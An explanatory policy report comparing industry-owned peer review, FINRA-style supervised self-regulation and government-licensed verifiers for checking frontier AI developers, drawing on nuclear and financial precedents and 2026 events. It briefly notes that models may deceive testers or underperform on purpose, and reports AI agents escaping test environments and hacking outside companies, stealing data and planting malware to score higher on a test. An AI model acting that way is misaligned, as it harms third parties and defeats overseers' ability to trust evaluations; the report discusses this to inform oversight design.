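# Industry-Owned Peer Review and Government-Licensed Private Verifiers for Frontier AI

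## Who should check the companies that build the most capable AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and report the results themselves. Some lawmakers and researchers, and several of the developers, now want someone else to check the models too. The two competing proposals are industry-owned peer review and government-licensed private verifiers.

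AI developers could jointly own and fund a body that inspects them, as American nuclear operators have done since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident. Alternatively, a government could license private organisations that compete for the developers' business, with each developer paying one of them to assess it. Supervised self-regulation is a middle option, in which an industry funds a body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency oversees that body. In the United States, for example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

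The threshold for calling an AI system "frontier" is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from more than twenty organisations, defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of ability tests. The threshold rises as the best systems improve, so a company that stops advancing drops out of the class. The paper defines a developer as a company that trains such a model from scratch or adds substantially to its abilities, so a bank that puts its logo on another company's chatbot is not a developer.

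Lawmakers more often use proxies such as computing power, revenue or spending, which are easier to measure but become outdated. Early rules counted the computing power used in the first phase of training, which is now a less useful measure because later training and longer computation on each question account for more of a model's ability. A definition based on general ability could miss a model trained on specialised data that is dangerous in one field but scores badly overall.

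### Why public information is not enough

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses nearly every request for help with a biological weapon. A reader cannot tell how the testers phrased the requests, whether a patient attacker could get past the refusals, or whether the company left out a worse result. Outside researchers can test the public product themselves, but according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. They could question the model but could not see its internal workings or the company's documents.

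Publishing everything would not solve this. A full description of a model's safeguards helps people who want to break them, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. A developer may also keep a powerful model for its own research, or give selected customers a version with fewer restrictions, and even extensive testing of the public product will reveal little about either.

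The models also make checking harder, because they may give deceptive answers or deliberately do badly on a test. When several models work together on a problem, the final answer shows little about how they reached it.

No test of a model can show whether a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, or whether managers pressed the safety staff to sign off before a launch date. Only records and interviews can settle these questions. Even a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their systems constantly.

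A developer's own staff can see all of this, but they work for a company that gains from a quick release. The case for an outside checker is that few people have this access without also having a stake in the answer.

Governments already do some of this checking. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues propose using private auditors under public rules. They doubt that governments can do most of the checking, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace. They also prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution.

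The staffing part of that argument is weaker than it looks. By the organizations' own approximate figures, the British institute has over 100 technical staff, while METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known private evaluators, have 21 to 50 and 15 to 20 employees respectively. Still, both competing designs start from the premise that people outside government will do the inspecting.

### Five jobs

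Checking a company involves five jobs: setting the standard, inspecting, certifying, punishing and publishing the results. Much of the disagreement about who should check AI companies comes from treating these jobs as one. For a restaurant, the council writes the hygiene code, an inspector opens the fridges and takes the temperature of the chicken, an official signs a statement that the kitchen passed, a court can fine the owner or close the place, and the grade goes up in the window for customers to read.

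The same body may do all five, but it need not. In company accounting, private firms inspect the books while public authorities set the rules and enforce them. So someone who says the AI industry should regulate itself may mean only that the developers' engineers should draft the technical standards, or may mean that the developers should decide whether and how to punish one another.

Frontier developers now do more of their own oversight than the term "third-party testing" suggests. They write their own safety policies, which California law already requires the large ones to publish. They usually let in outside evaluators under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. The evaluators do all or part of the inspection. Hardly anyone issues certificates, except in ordinary computer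 security, where they are routine.

The White House accord covers only part of the work of checking AI companies. Six companies signed these voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. In December they agreed on deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they would check against, and each company sets its own standards. None of the dated commitments involves a certificate, a penalty or a published audit finding, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

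### The vocabulary

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities and claims by a qualified party, who then reports whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. For example, an accountant might audit a charity by comparing its books with its bank statements. Audits vary in thoroughness, so Brundage and colleagues grade them on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice in AI, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which nobody can yet carry out, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

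In the nuclear industry, peer review means that a team drawn partly from other operators inspects one operator's safety practices against criteria they all accept. The reviewers know the work from experience, but they are also colleagues of the people they inspect and, in a commercial industry, their rivals.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, like the safety mark on a kettle. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, like a driving licence. In the licensed-verifier design, the checker holds the licence, not the AI company. Britain's annual roadworthiness test for cars works similarly. The state authorises private garages to test cars, and the car's owner picks a garage and pays it.

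An outcome standard specifies a result and leaves the method open. For example, a rule that neighbours must not hear your music after eleven is an outcome standard, while a rule that the volume must stay below four governs the method. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop the non-profit held in February 2026, puts outcome standards at the centre of the licensed-verifier design, in which governments state the safety results they want and verifiers work out how to test for them. The required result can stay fixed while the technology changes, but somebody must measure it, and measuring whether a model poses an acceptable risk is much harder than checking whether music can be heard next door.

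The remaining two terms describe ways checking goes wrong. Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. A restaurant inspector who has eaten free at the same places for ten years may find it hard to fail them, even without ever having taken a bribe.

In a race to the bottom, competition loosens standards. If drivers learn which garage passes rusty cars, a stricter garage loses customers until it relaxes its standards too. The AI companies under inspection can also race to the bottom, each cutting corners on safety because a rival will otherwise release first. Fathom expects competing AI verifiers to race to the top instead, towards better tests, while Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" wherever auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate.

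### The designs side by side

The table shows each design in its basic form. It bases the industry-owned body on INPO, supervised self-regulation on FINRA, and licensed verifiers on the scheme that Fathom describes.

| | Industry-owned body | Supervised self-regulation | Government-licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the checker? | The developers, jointly | No outside owner: a non-profit body of member firms, under a government agency | Private owners or non-profits, separate from the developer |
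| Who sets the standard? | The members, through the body | The body drafts the rules and the agency approves them | The government sets the outcome; the verifier chooses the tests |
| Who chooses the checker? | The members collectively: one body inspects them all | No one firm: a single body covers the industry, and firms must join | Each developer, from the licensed list |
| Who pays? | The members, through dues | The members, through fees | The developer, as the verifier's client |
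| Who sees the findings? | The inspected company, with limited sight for fellow members and the government | The inspected firm and the agency; the public sees formal penalties | The developer; the government and the public only as far as the rules require |
| Who can sanction? | The members, by pressure or exclusion, without legal penalties | The body can fine, suspend or expel; the agency can overrule it or act itself | The verifier can refuse a certificate; the government can withdraw the verifier's licence |

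The industry provides the money in all three designs. A member of a common body must pay its fee whether or not it likes the inspector's findings, while a verifier's client can take its fee to a competing verifier. However, the members of an industry-owned body govern the organisation that judges them, whereas a verifier's client does not sit on the verifier's board.

A developer might also operate without any checker. American brokerage firms that deal with the public must submit to FINRA's oversight, and the licensed-verifier design grew out of a proposal for a full "regulatory market", in which companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. California's law, however, expressly lets developers operate without hiring a verifier, according to the enacted text reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026).

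Several of these arrangements moved from proposal to plan in 2026. On 9 September California's governor signed SB 813, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", the law's name for licensed verifiers. With it he signed a bill that requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight, to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the body is modelled on FINRA. The SEC oversees FINRA, but the planned body has no equivalent overseer, so for now it counts as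 industry-owned. Neither scheme is likely to be of use before the White House deadline. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the six companies are due to have hired their auditors, so they will have no state list to choose from.

The two designs can be compared on independence, pressure towards leniency, technical depth and public accountability. A checker is independent if it can give bad news to a company that owns or pays it. Pressure towards leniency builds over years, as verifiers compete for clients or as rivals who share an inspector find reasons to go easy on one another. Technical depth depends on whether the checker has people who understand a frontier model and enough access to judge it. Public accountability depends on who outside the industry learns what the checker found, and whether any of them has the power to act on it.

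## The case for a peer-review body owned by the developers

Supporters of an industry-owned body point to INPO, which has inspected American nuclear plants for more than four decades and has a reputation for toughness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects the same plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes its chair, Ho Nieh, describing INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Supporters reason that if power companies could build an inspector that is harder on them than the government is, AI developers could do the same.

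### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities had ordered 237 nuclear plants between 1965 and 1978, and the industry cancelled 97 of them (Ellis 2015, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, slides). The accident was one cause, but the industry's prospects had begun to worsen earlier in the 1970s. A panel set up by President Carter recommended a body to raise operating standards (Claims Journal 2010), and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, though no law required it. Ellis, a retired admiral who had run INPO, names W. S. Lee of Duke Power as the one strong leader who brought the industry along, and describes the terms on which the other companies joined as an ultimatum.

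Membership is still voluntary in law, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, which meant 26 companies when Ellis gave his talk. A board of utility executives governs INPO, but outsiders also have a role. Ellis notes that the chief executive comes from outside the industry. An advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly outsiders, reviews INPO's work, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, though it can only advise.

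INPO's inspectors judge every plant against the same performance objectives and criteria. INPO's members helped write these and then committed to meeting them, according to an account of INPO on the NRC's website. Ellis likens the arrangement to an open-book quiz, because a plant's managers know in advance what the inspectors will look for. NRC rules set a legal minimum, whereas INPO's criteria describe excellence, so a plant can comply with every federal rule and still do badly in an INPO inspection.

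INPO then sends a team of its own technical staff and employees of other utilities to evaluate the plant and the company's head office. Sources mostly call the visits "periodic", but a student essay published by Northwood University (2025) puts the interval at 18 to 24 months. Between visits, INPO monitors the plant's operating data. The visits also spread good practice, since a maintenance manager who inspects another utility's plant brings back ideas for their own.

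At the end the team briefs the chief executive in person, in what Ellis calls tough language, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. INPO keeps the report confidential, which Ellis counts among the reasons the system works. At INPO's conference for chief executives, each can see how the others' plants scored, and the head of a large utility may find a bad grade there harder to bear than a letter from a regulator.

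Insurance adds financial pressure to the embarrassment. American nuclear plants buy property cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL sells only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). A utility could in theory leave INPO, but it would then struggle to insure its reactors.

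The NRC can revoke a plant's licence, and INPO has used that power indirectly. In one case that Trout cites, INPO passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the NRC, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The NRC also relies on INPO for parts of the oversight of training, and the two bodies jointly prepared the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022), the official American account of reactor safety for other governments.

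People have long debated how far the regulator should rely on the industry's inspector. The GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reviewed the relationship after two members of the House of Representatives wrote that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's work if the agency used them properly (GAO 1991). More recently, according to Camacho, Nieh has justified a plan to reduce federal inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. An industry inspector's success can therefore be used to justify weakening the public regulator it depends on.

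### Why competitors might be strict with one another

INPO did not go easy on its members, even though they fund it and choose its board. The best-known explanation is in Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, for which he conducted well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices in the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island and a transformation afterwards in which INPO was a powerful force.

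He argues that most people cannot tell a well-run nuclear operator from a badly run one, so an accident at one plant turns voters and politicians against all of them. Each company therefore has a financial stake in the worst-run plant in the country, which it does not own and cannot fix. A joint inspector gives it some influence there. Owning the inspector doesn't give companies a reason to want a lenient one, because each is paying for protection against the others' mistakes. Power Magazine quotes an industry saying that "an accident at any plant is an accident at every plant".

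Later accidents bear this out. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, nearly all of Japan's reactors stood idle for several years, including those whose owners had nothing to do with it. Germany went on to phase out nuclear power.

Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, emphasises a more direct financial link. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability in the United States, operators must help pay for a large accident at anyone's plant. In his account, Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other. But shared liability alone had not been enough to make them police themselves effectively. Trout points out that Congress added the shared payment in 1975, and that the operators did not set up an effective body to do so until the accident four years later.

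Shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. The parties abruptly settled, and Trout reports that other plant owners had pressed them to do so to avoid more bad publicity. Rees's argument explains why an operator would want a rival's faults corrected, but not why it would want the public to hear about them.

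### What happened to safety after 1979

American plants run far better than they used to. According to Ellis, the typical plant's capability factor, the share of its maximum output that it can deliver, rose from 63 to 92 per cent, and its unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. These figures measure reliability as much as safety, but the two overlap, because an emergency shutdown often means that something has gone wrong. Shutdowns are also expensive. Jeff Place, a senior INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million.

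INPO's contribution is harder to isolate. Camacho describes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect in 1998 and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That is better evidence than the trend alone, but every utility had joined, so researchers had no American plants outside INPO for comparison.

Much else changed around the same time. In 1975 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and made the NRC a separate regulator. After the accident, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), Congress and the NRC's own leaders directed the agency to put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulations and tougher enforcement in the same years. The mutual insurer was also new. In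 the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979, but Edwin Lyman (2009) found the frequency of serious near misses alarming. The worst recent one he describes was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. The NRC had let the owner postpone a shutdown for a leak inspection on top of the reactor vessel, where corrosion turned out to have eaten deep into the steel. INPO had been reviewing American plants for two decades by then. It probably deserves a good part of the credit for the improvement since 1979, but nobody can say how much.

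### Who has proposed an INPO for AI

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article, Akhil Bhardwaj borrows Rees's phrase to call the largest AI companies hostages of one another. He considers government regulation essential but thinks the companies could act sooner, using the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a blueprint. Like Rees, he worries that one company's accident could damage the others, but he also worries that when one company pushes ahead recklessly, the rest will feel they have to follow or will take it as permission. Nuclear utilities rarely had that problem, because a careless operator in Ohio put little pressure on one in Georgia to be careless too.

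Trout's more detailed plan would copy the link between INPO and its insurer more than INPO itself. (He works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research.) The government would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through a single mutual insurer that they owned. The insurer would monitor its members and set conditions for their cover. It could also pay for safety research that no company would fund alone because its rivals would benefit. Members could vote on the insurer's board, so competing developers would have some say over one another's conduct. Trout adds that the government's endorsement could protect developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on safety.

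He has two problems in mind. The first is that a developer that cuts corners gains the whole advantage while its competitors share the damage to the industry's reputation, so each has a reason to leave caution to the others. The second would remain even if every developer meant well. If ten laboratories each decide separately whether a powerful system is safe to release, the most optimistic can release one even if the other nine think it is dangerous. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Peer review would help with it directly, because the optimist would have to explain the decision to people who had looked at similar evidence and decided to wait.

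The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, treats INPO as one of several American precedents, along with FINRA and the private laboratories that certify electrical goods. He takes from them the political economist Andy Hall's list of what effective regulation needs: independent assessors with real expertise, consequences for staying out, wide enough membership to prevent free riding, and regulators, insurers or courts to back up the verdicts. INPO has all of these. Ferguson finds nothing comparable in AI, where the nearest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that six AI companies backed in 2023. He notes that it is not a regulator, and Trout writes that it has a very long way to go to become another INPO.

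Only a minority of people who favor nuclear comparisons support an INPO for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews such comparisons, and the domestic safety proposals it covers mostly involve laws and public regulators. Some would require developers to show in advance that their risks fall below a set threshold. Others would adapt nuclear liability law or require companies to report accidents and near misses.

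### Whether AI developers meet INPO's conditions

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, Ellis and a former head of INPO explained INPO's system to the presidential commission investigating the disaster, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission recommended a similar private body for oil and gas, though its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. Five years later, Ellis was still asking, in the subtitle of a talk, why nobody could replicate INPO. He answered that the nuclear industry had gone through one transforming crisis and had the unusual advantages of little competition, nearly identical technology and no trade secrets to protect.

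Rees's argument and the history of INPO suggest six conditions for industry-owned peer review to work: a shared fate, similar technology, no competition for customers, a strong public regulator, insurers with a stake in the results, and agreed good practice. In 2026 AI developers largely have similar technology and partly share a fate, but they fall short on the other four conditions.

The events of 2026 gave developers reason to feel like hostages to one another's failures. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected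 a test environment to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and that nobody had noticed at the time. A peer reviewer who had asked each company to check its logs might have found these break-ins sooner.

The public reaction also falls on the industry as a whole. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76 per cent of Americans wanted AI regulated, and a count of at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Many of those opponents were probably more worried about electricity bills than rogue software. But after an AI accident, someone who loses trust in one chatbot can subscribe to a rival the same afternoon, whereas a household cannot easily change its power station after a nuclear accident. Part of the harm to one AI company is therefore a gain for its competitors,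 which weakens their reason to help it improve.

The leading developers' technology is similar enough for peer review to make sense. They all train large general-purpose models and refine them with related methods, so an engineer from one company would understand most of what they saw at another. The difficulty is that these methods change far more often than reactor designs do, and even a switch to smaller reactors causes problems for INPO, whose framework was developed around large conventional ones. Aalo Atomics, a reactor start-up, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to the framework, partly because adapting it to small reactors raises questions that need careful thought.

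Competition is the biggest obstacle. Nuclear utilities mostly served their own regions, so a utility lost no business by sharing a better maintenance routine with a neighbour. A frontier developer earns back much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, and Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that every week of delay shortens that period. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how Anthropic has already given up a commitment on new model releases, explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. A company that received bad findings from a peer review would face the same pressure, and the reviewers' employers would gain from any delay the reviewers recommended.

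Secrecy makes this worse, because a visiting engineer from Google could learn a great deal about how OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would have good reason to refuse the visit. An AI body could instead use permanent staff or people who had left the industry, and have them sign strict confidentiality agreements. But it would lose some of what makes INPO's teams good, since many of their members do the same job at another plant and return to it the following week.

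No regulator like the NRC oversees American AI developers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a budget of about $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than the pay of one senior researcher at a top AI company. In June 2026 the president signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Washington has some leverage, and the Hyperdimensional article complains about a federal policy of restricting releases. But frontier developers need no licence to operate, so an inspector whose findings a company ignored could not take them to an agency with the power to revoke one. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the White House accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

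A weaker substitute is the threat of regulation. Trout cites research by Rees and Neil Gunningham which suggests that self-regulation lasts only while companies fear that the government will otherwise step in. Polls give AI developers reason to fear this. The threat may get them to set up a peer-review body, but the body would still need someone to turn to when a member refuses to change.

According to Trout, the AI insurance policies on sale in 2025 covered small and medium-sized product failures, but not the catastrophes that an INPO for AI would exist to prevent. He estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Insurance alone would not be enough, since Three Mile Island's owners already had liability cover from an older insurer, American Nuclear Insurers. Trout thinks a mutual does better because its policyholders own it and bear one another's losses. That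 is plausible, but the nuclear industry is a single case, and NEIL's effect there is hard to separate from the effects of INPO and stricter regulation, which arrived at the same time.

AI developers also have not agreed on what good practice is. Trout notes that no company has more than a few years' experience with this technology, and that some of the methods for testing and controlling it are even newer. Under the White House accord, each company is still writing its own minimum standards. A reviewer of AI safety can often say only that companies do a task differently, whereas an INPO inspector can tell a plant manager that other plants do it better and name the one to visit.

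Supporters of an INPO for AI can reply that the nuclear industry did not meet all of these conditions in 1979 either. It wrote its criteria and set up its mutual insurer after the accident, and AI developers could do the same without waiting for a disaster. This argument holds for good practice and partly for insurance, but not for competition or the regulator. American utilities already had regional markets and a federal agency that could close their plants, and AI developers cannot create either by agreement among themselves.

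INPO now has to recruit companies that are new to nuclear power. Dozens of them, many started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it hoped to join as early as this year. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers are more likely to regard INPO as red tape because they have not yet seen how it can improve a plant's reliability. They also did not go through the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which led the industry to create INPO.

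## Supervised self-regulation on the FINRA model, and the developers' plan for their own body

A new American brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, whereas a reactor start-up can put off joining INPO. Industry funds both bodies, but FINRA's rules have the force of law, and a federal agency, the SEC, supervises it. During 2026, several rival AI developers and a member of the US cabinet supported this arrangement as a way to oversee frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a version that no federal agency would supervise.

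### How FINRA works

The SEC has governed financial markets through self-regulatory organisations since 1934, as Thomas, then a Harvard law student, explained in April 2026. These organisations include the stock exchanges and FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. A company can choose which exchange to list on, and so which exchange's rules to follow, but a stockbroker has to follow FINRA's rules. As a result, FINRA's rules govern at least one side of nearly every securities trade in the United States. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

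FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers, keep records and guard against fraud, and the SEC has the final say over them. A major rewrite goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. INPO's criteria, by contrast, bind its members only by agreement.

FINRA's own staff examine the firms, so no broker has to open its files to a rival's employee. That matters for AI, where trade secrets are one of the main obstacles to peer review. If the staff find a violation, FINRA can itself fine the firm, order it to compensate customers, suspend it or bar it for good, whereas an INPO inspector has to rely on embarrassment, the insurer and the nuclear regulator. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC appeal gives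 a firm that suspects FINRA of acting for its competitors a way to have a government agency review the case.

The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the current numbers at 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA's public governors can therefore outvote the industry governors, while INPO's outside advisers can only advise.

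### The proposals of April to July 2026

In his April article, Thomas proposed that Congress create a new agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds of computing power, revenue and research spending to join one self-regulatory organisation. He suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry group, into that organisation. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. The rules might set minimum testing periods before release, a minimum share of revenue for safety work, and outside audits.

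In his example, a new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. Its developer would then have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the developer released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. Thomas argues that a rule that binds everyone removes the competitive pressure that led Anthropic to give up its promise on new releases.

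Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) adopted the structure and called it a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as its supervisor. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The definition would later depend instead on whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

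Google's plan would begin with each developer publishing its own safety framework and an audit firm checking once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings before they finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later, once the FARO had some. Until then, a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. Tech Policy Press makes the broader criticism that, by setting out which risks need a special regulator, Google is also helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

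In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, went further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which describes a body that would test the models itself, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. Developers would at first share each frontier model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The tests would cover cybersecurity and biological threats, attempts by AI agents to get round their safeguards, and signs of deception. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

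Industry would provide most of the funding for the body Hassabis proposes, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. It would cover foreign and American models but exempt those below the frontier. If the danger seemed serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

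His competitors received the essay unusually well. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who has generally opposed anything like licensing, said it was better than direct government regulation.

Days later Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. The story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. An independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would help the developers set its safety standards.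 The story did not specify which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

The developers had their own reason to want a supervised body, since the alternative was further improvised orders from Washington. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its two best models, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive. Their enthusiasm for a supervised body is therefore weak evidence that they would accept strict rules.

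People also disagreed about whether the SEC was the right supervisor. Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Yet Thomas points out in his July article that Congress has used the same model in futures trading, electricity-grid reliability and horse racing. He thinks the SEC has unmatched experience supervising such bodies but lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. He would instead build the supervisor out of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models.

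### How the federal plan stalled

In early August the White House persuaded the leading developers to accept a voluntary framework under which the government could review frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy about this. Officials were circulating a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of the most advanced models, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach as plans for self-regulating body*, adds that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models at the same time.

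Reports differ on how much Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to do with the delay. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, says he raised concerns about the regulator in a call with President Trump during the week of 17 August. According to *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026), Trump called Zuckerberg, who did not ask him to drop the plan. Zuckerberg argued that the people running the body should share the president's light-touch approach. Stan instead attributes the delay to the draft order's failure to win enough support inside the administration.

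By September officials were weighing a FINRA-style body against a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin observes that the AI industry would run either one, and that Washington's plans for binding reviews of AI have repeatedly become voluntary after companies got in touch. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, in which 李 summarised The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

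Congress may still give the job to a government regulator instead of the industry. In early December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills that would create one in the Commerce Department.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and traced the idea to Hassabis's essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

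According to 李, SAFA's four main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, and run a scheme for qualifying independent auditors. The auditor scheme could prove useful quickly, because the White House accord obliges six companies to hire auditors and nobody has yet said what qualifies a person to audit a frontier developer. The scheme would also let the companies under audit decide who may audit them.

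The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add more. The group also had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work, or the terms of membership. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The group expected the first round to leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that the planners had not set out enforcement powers.

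The founders seem to want credibility with both political parties and with safety researchers, judging by the candidates for the body's leadership. For chief executive or chair, the group had discussed Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It had also discussed the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

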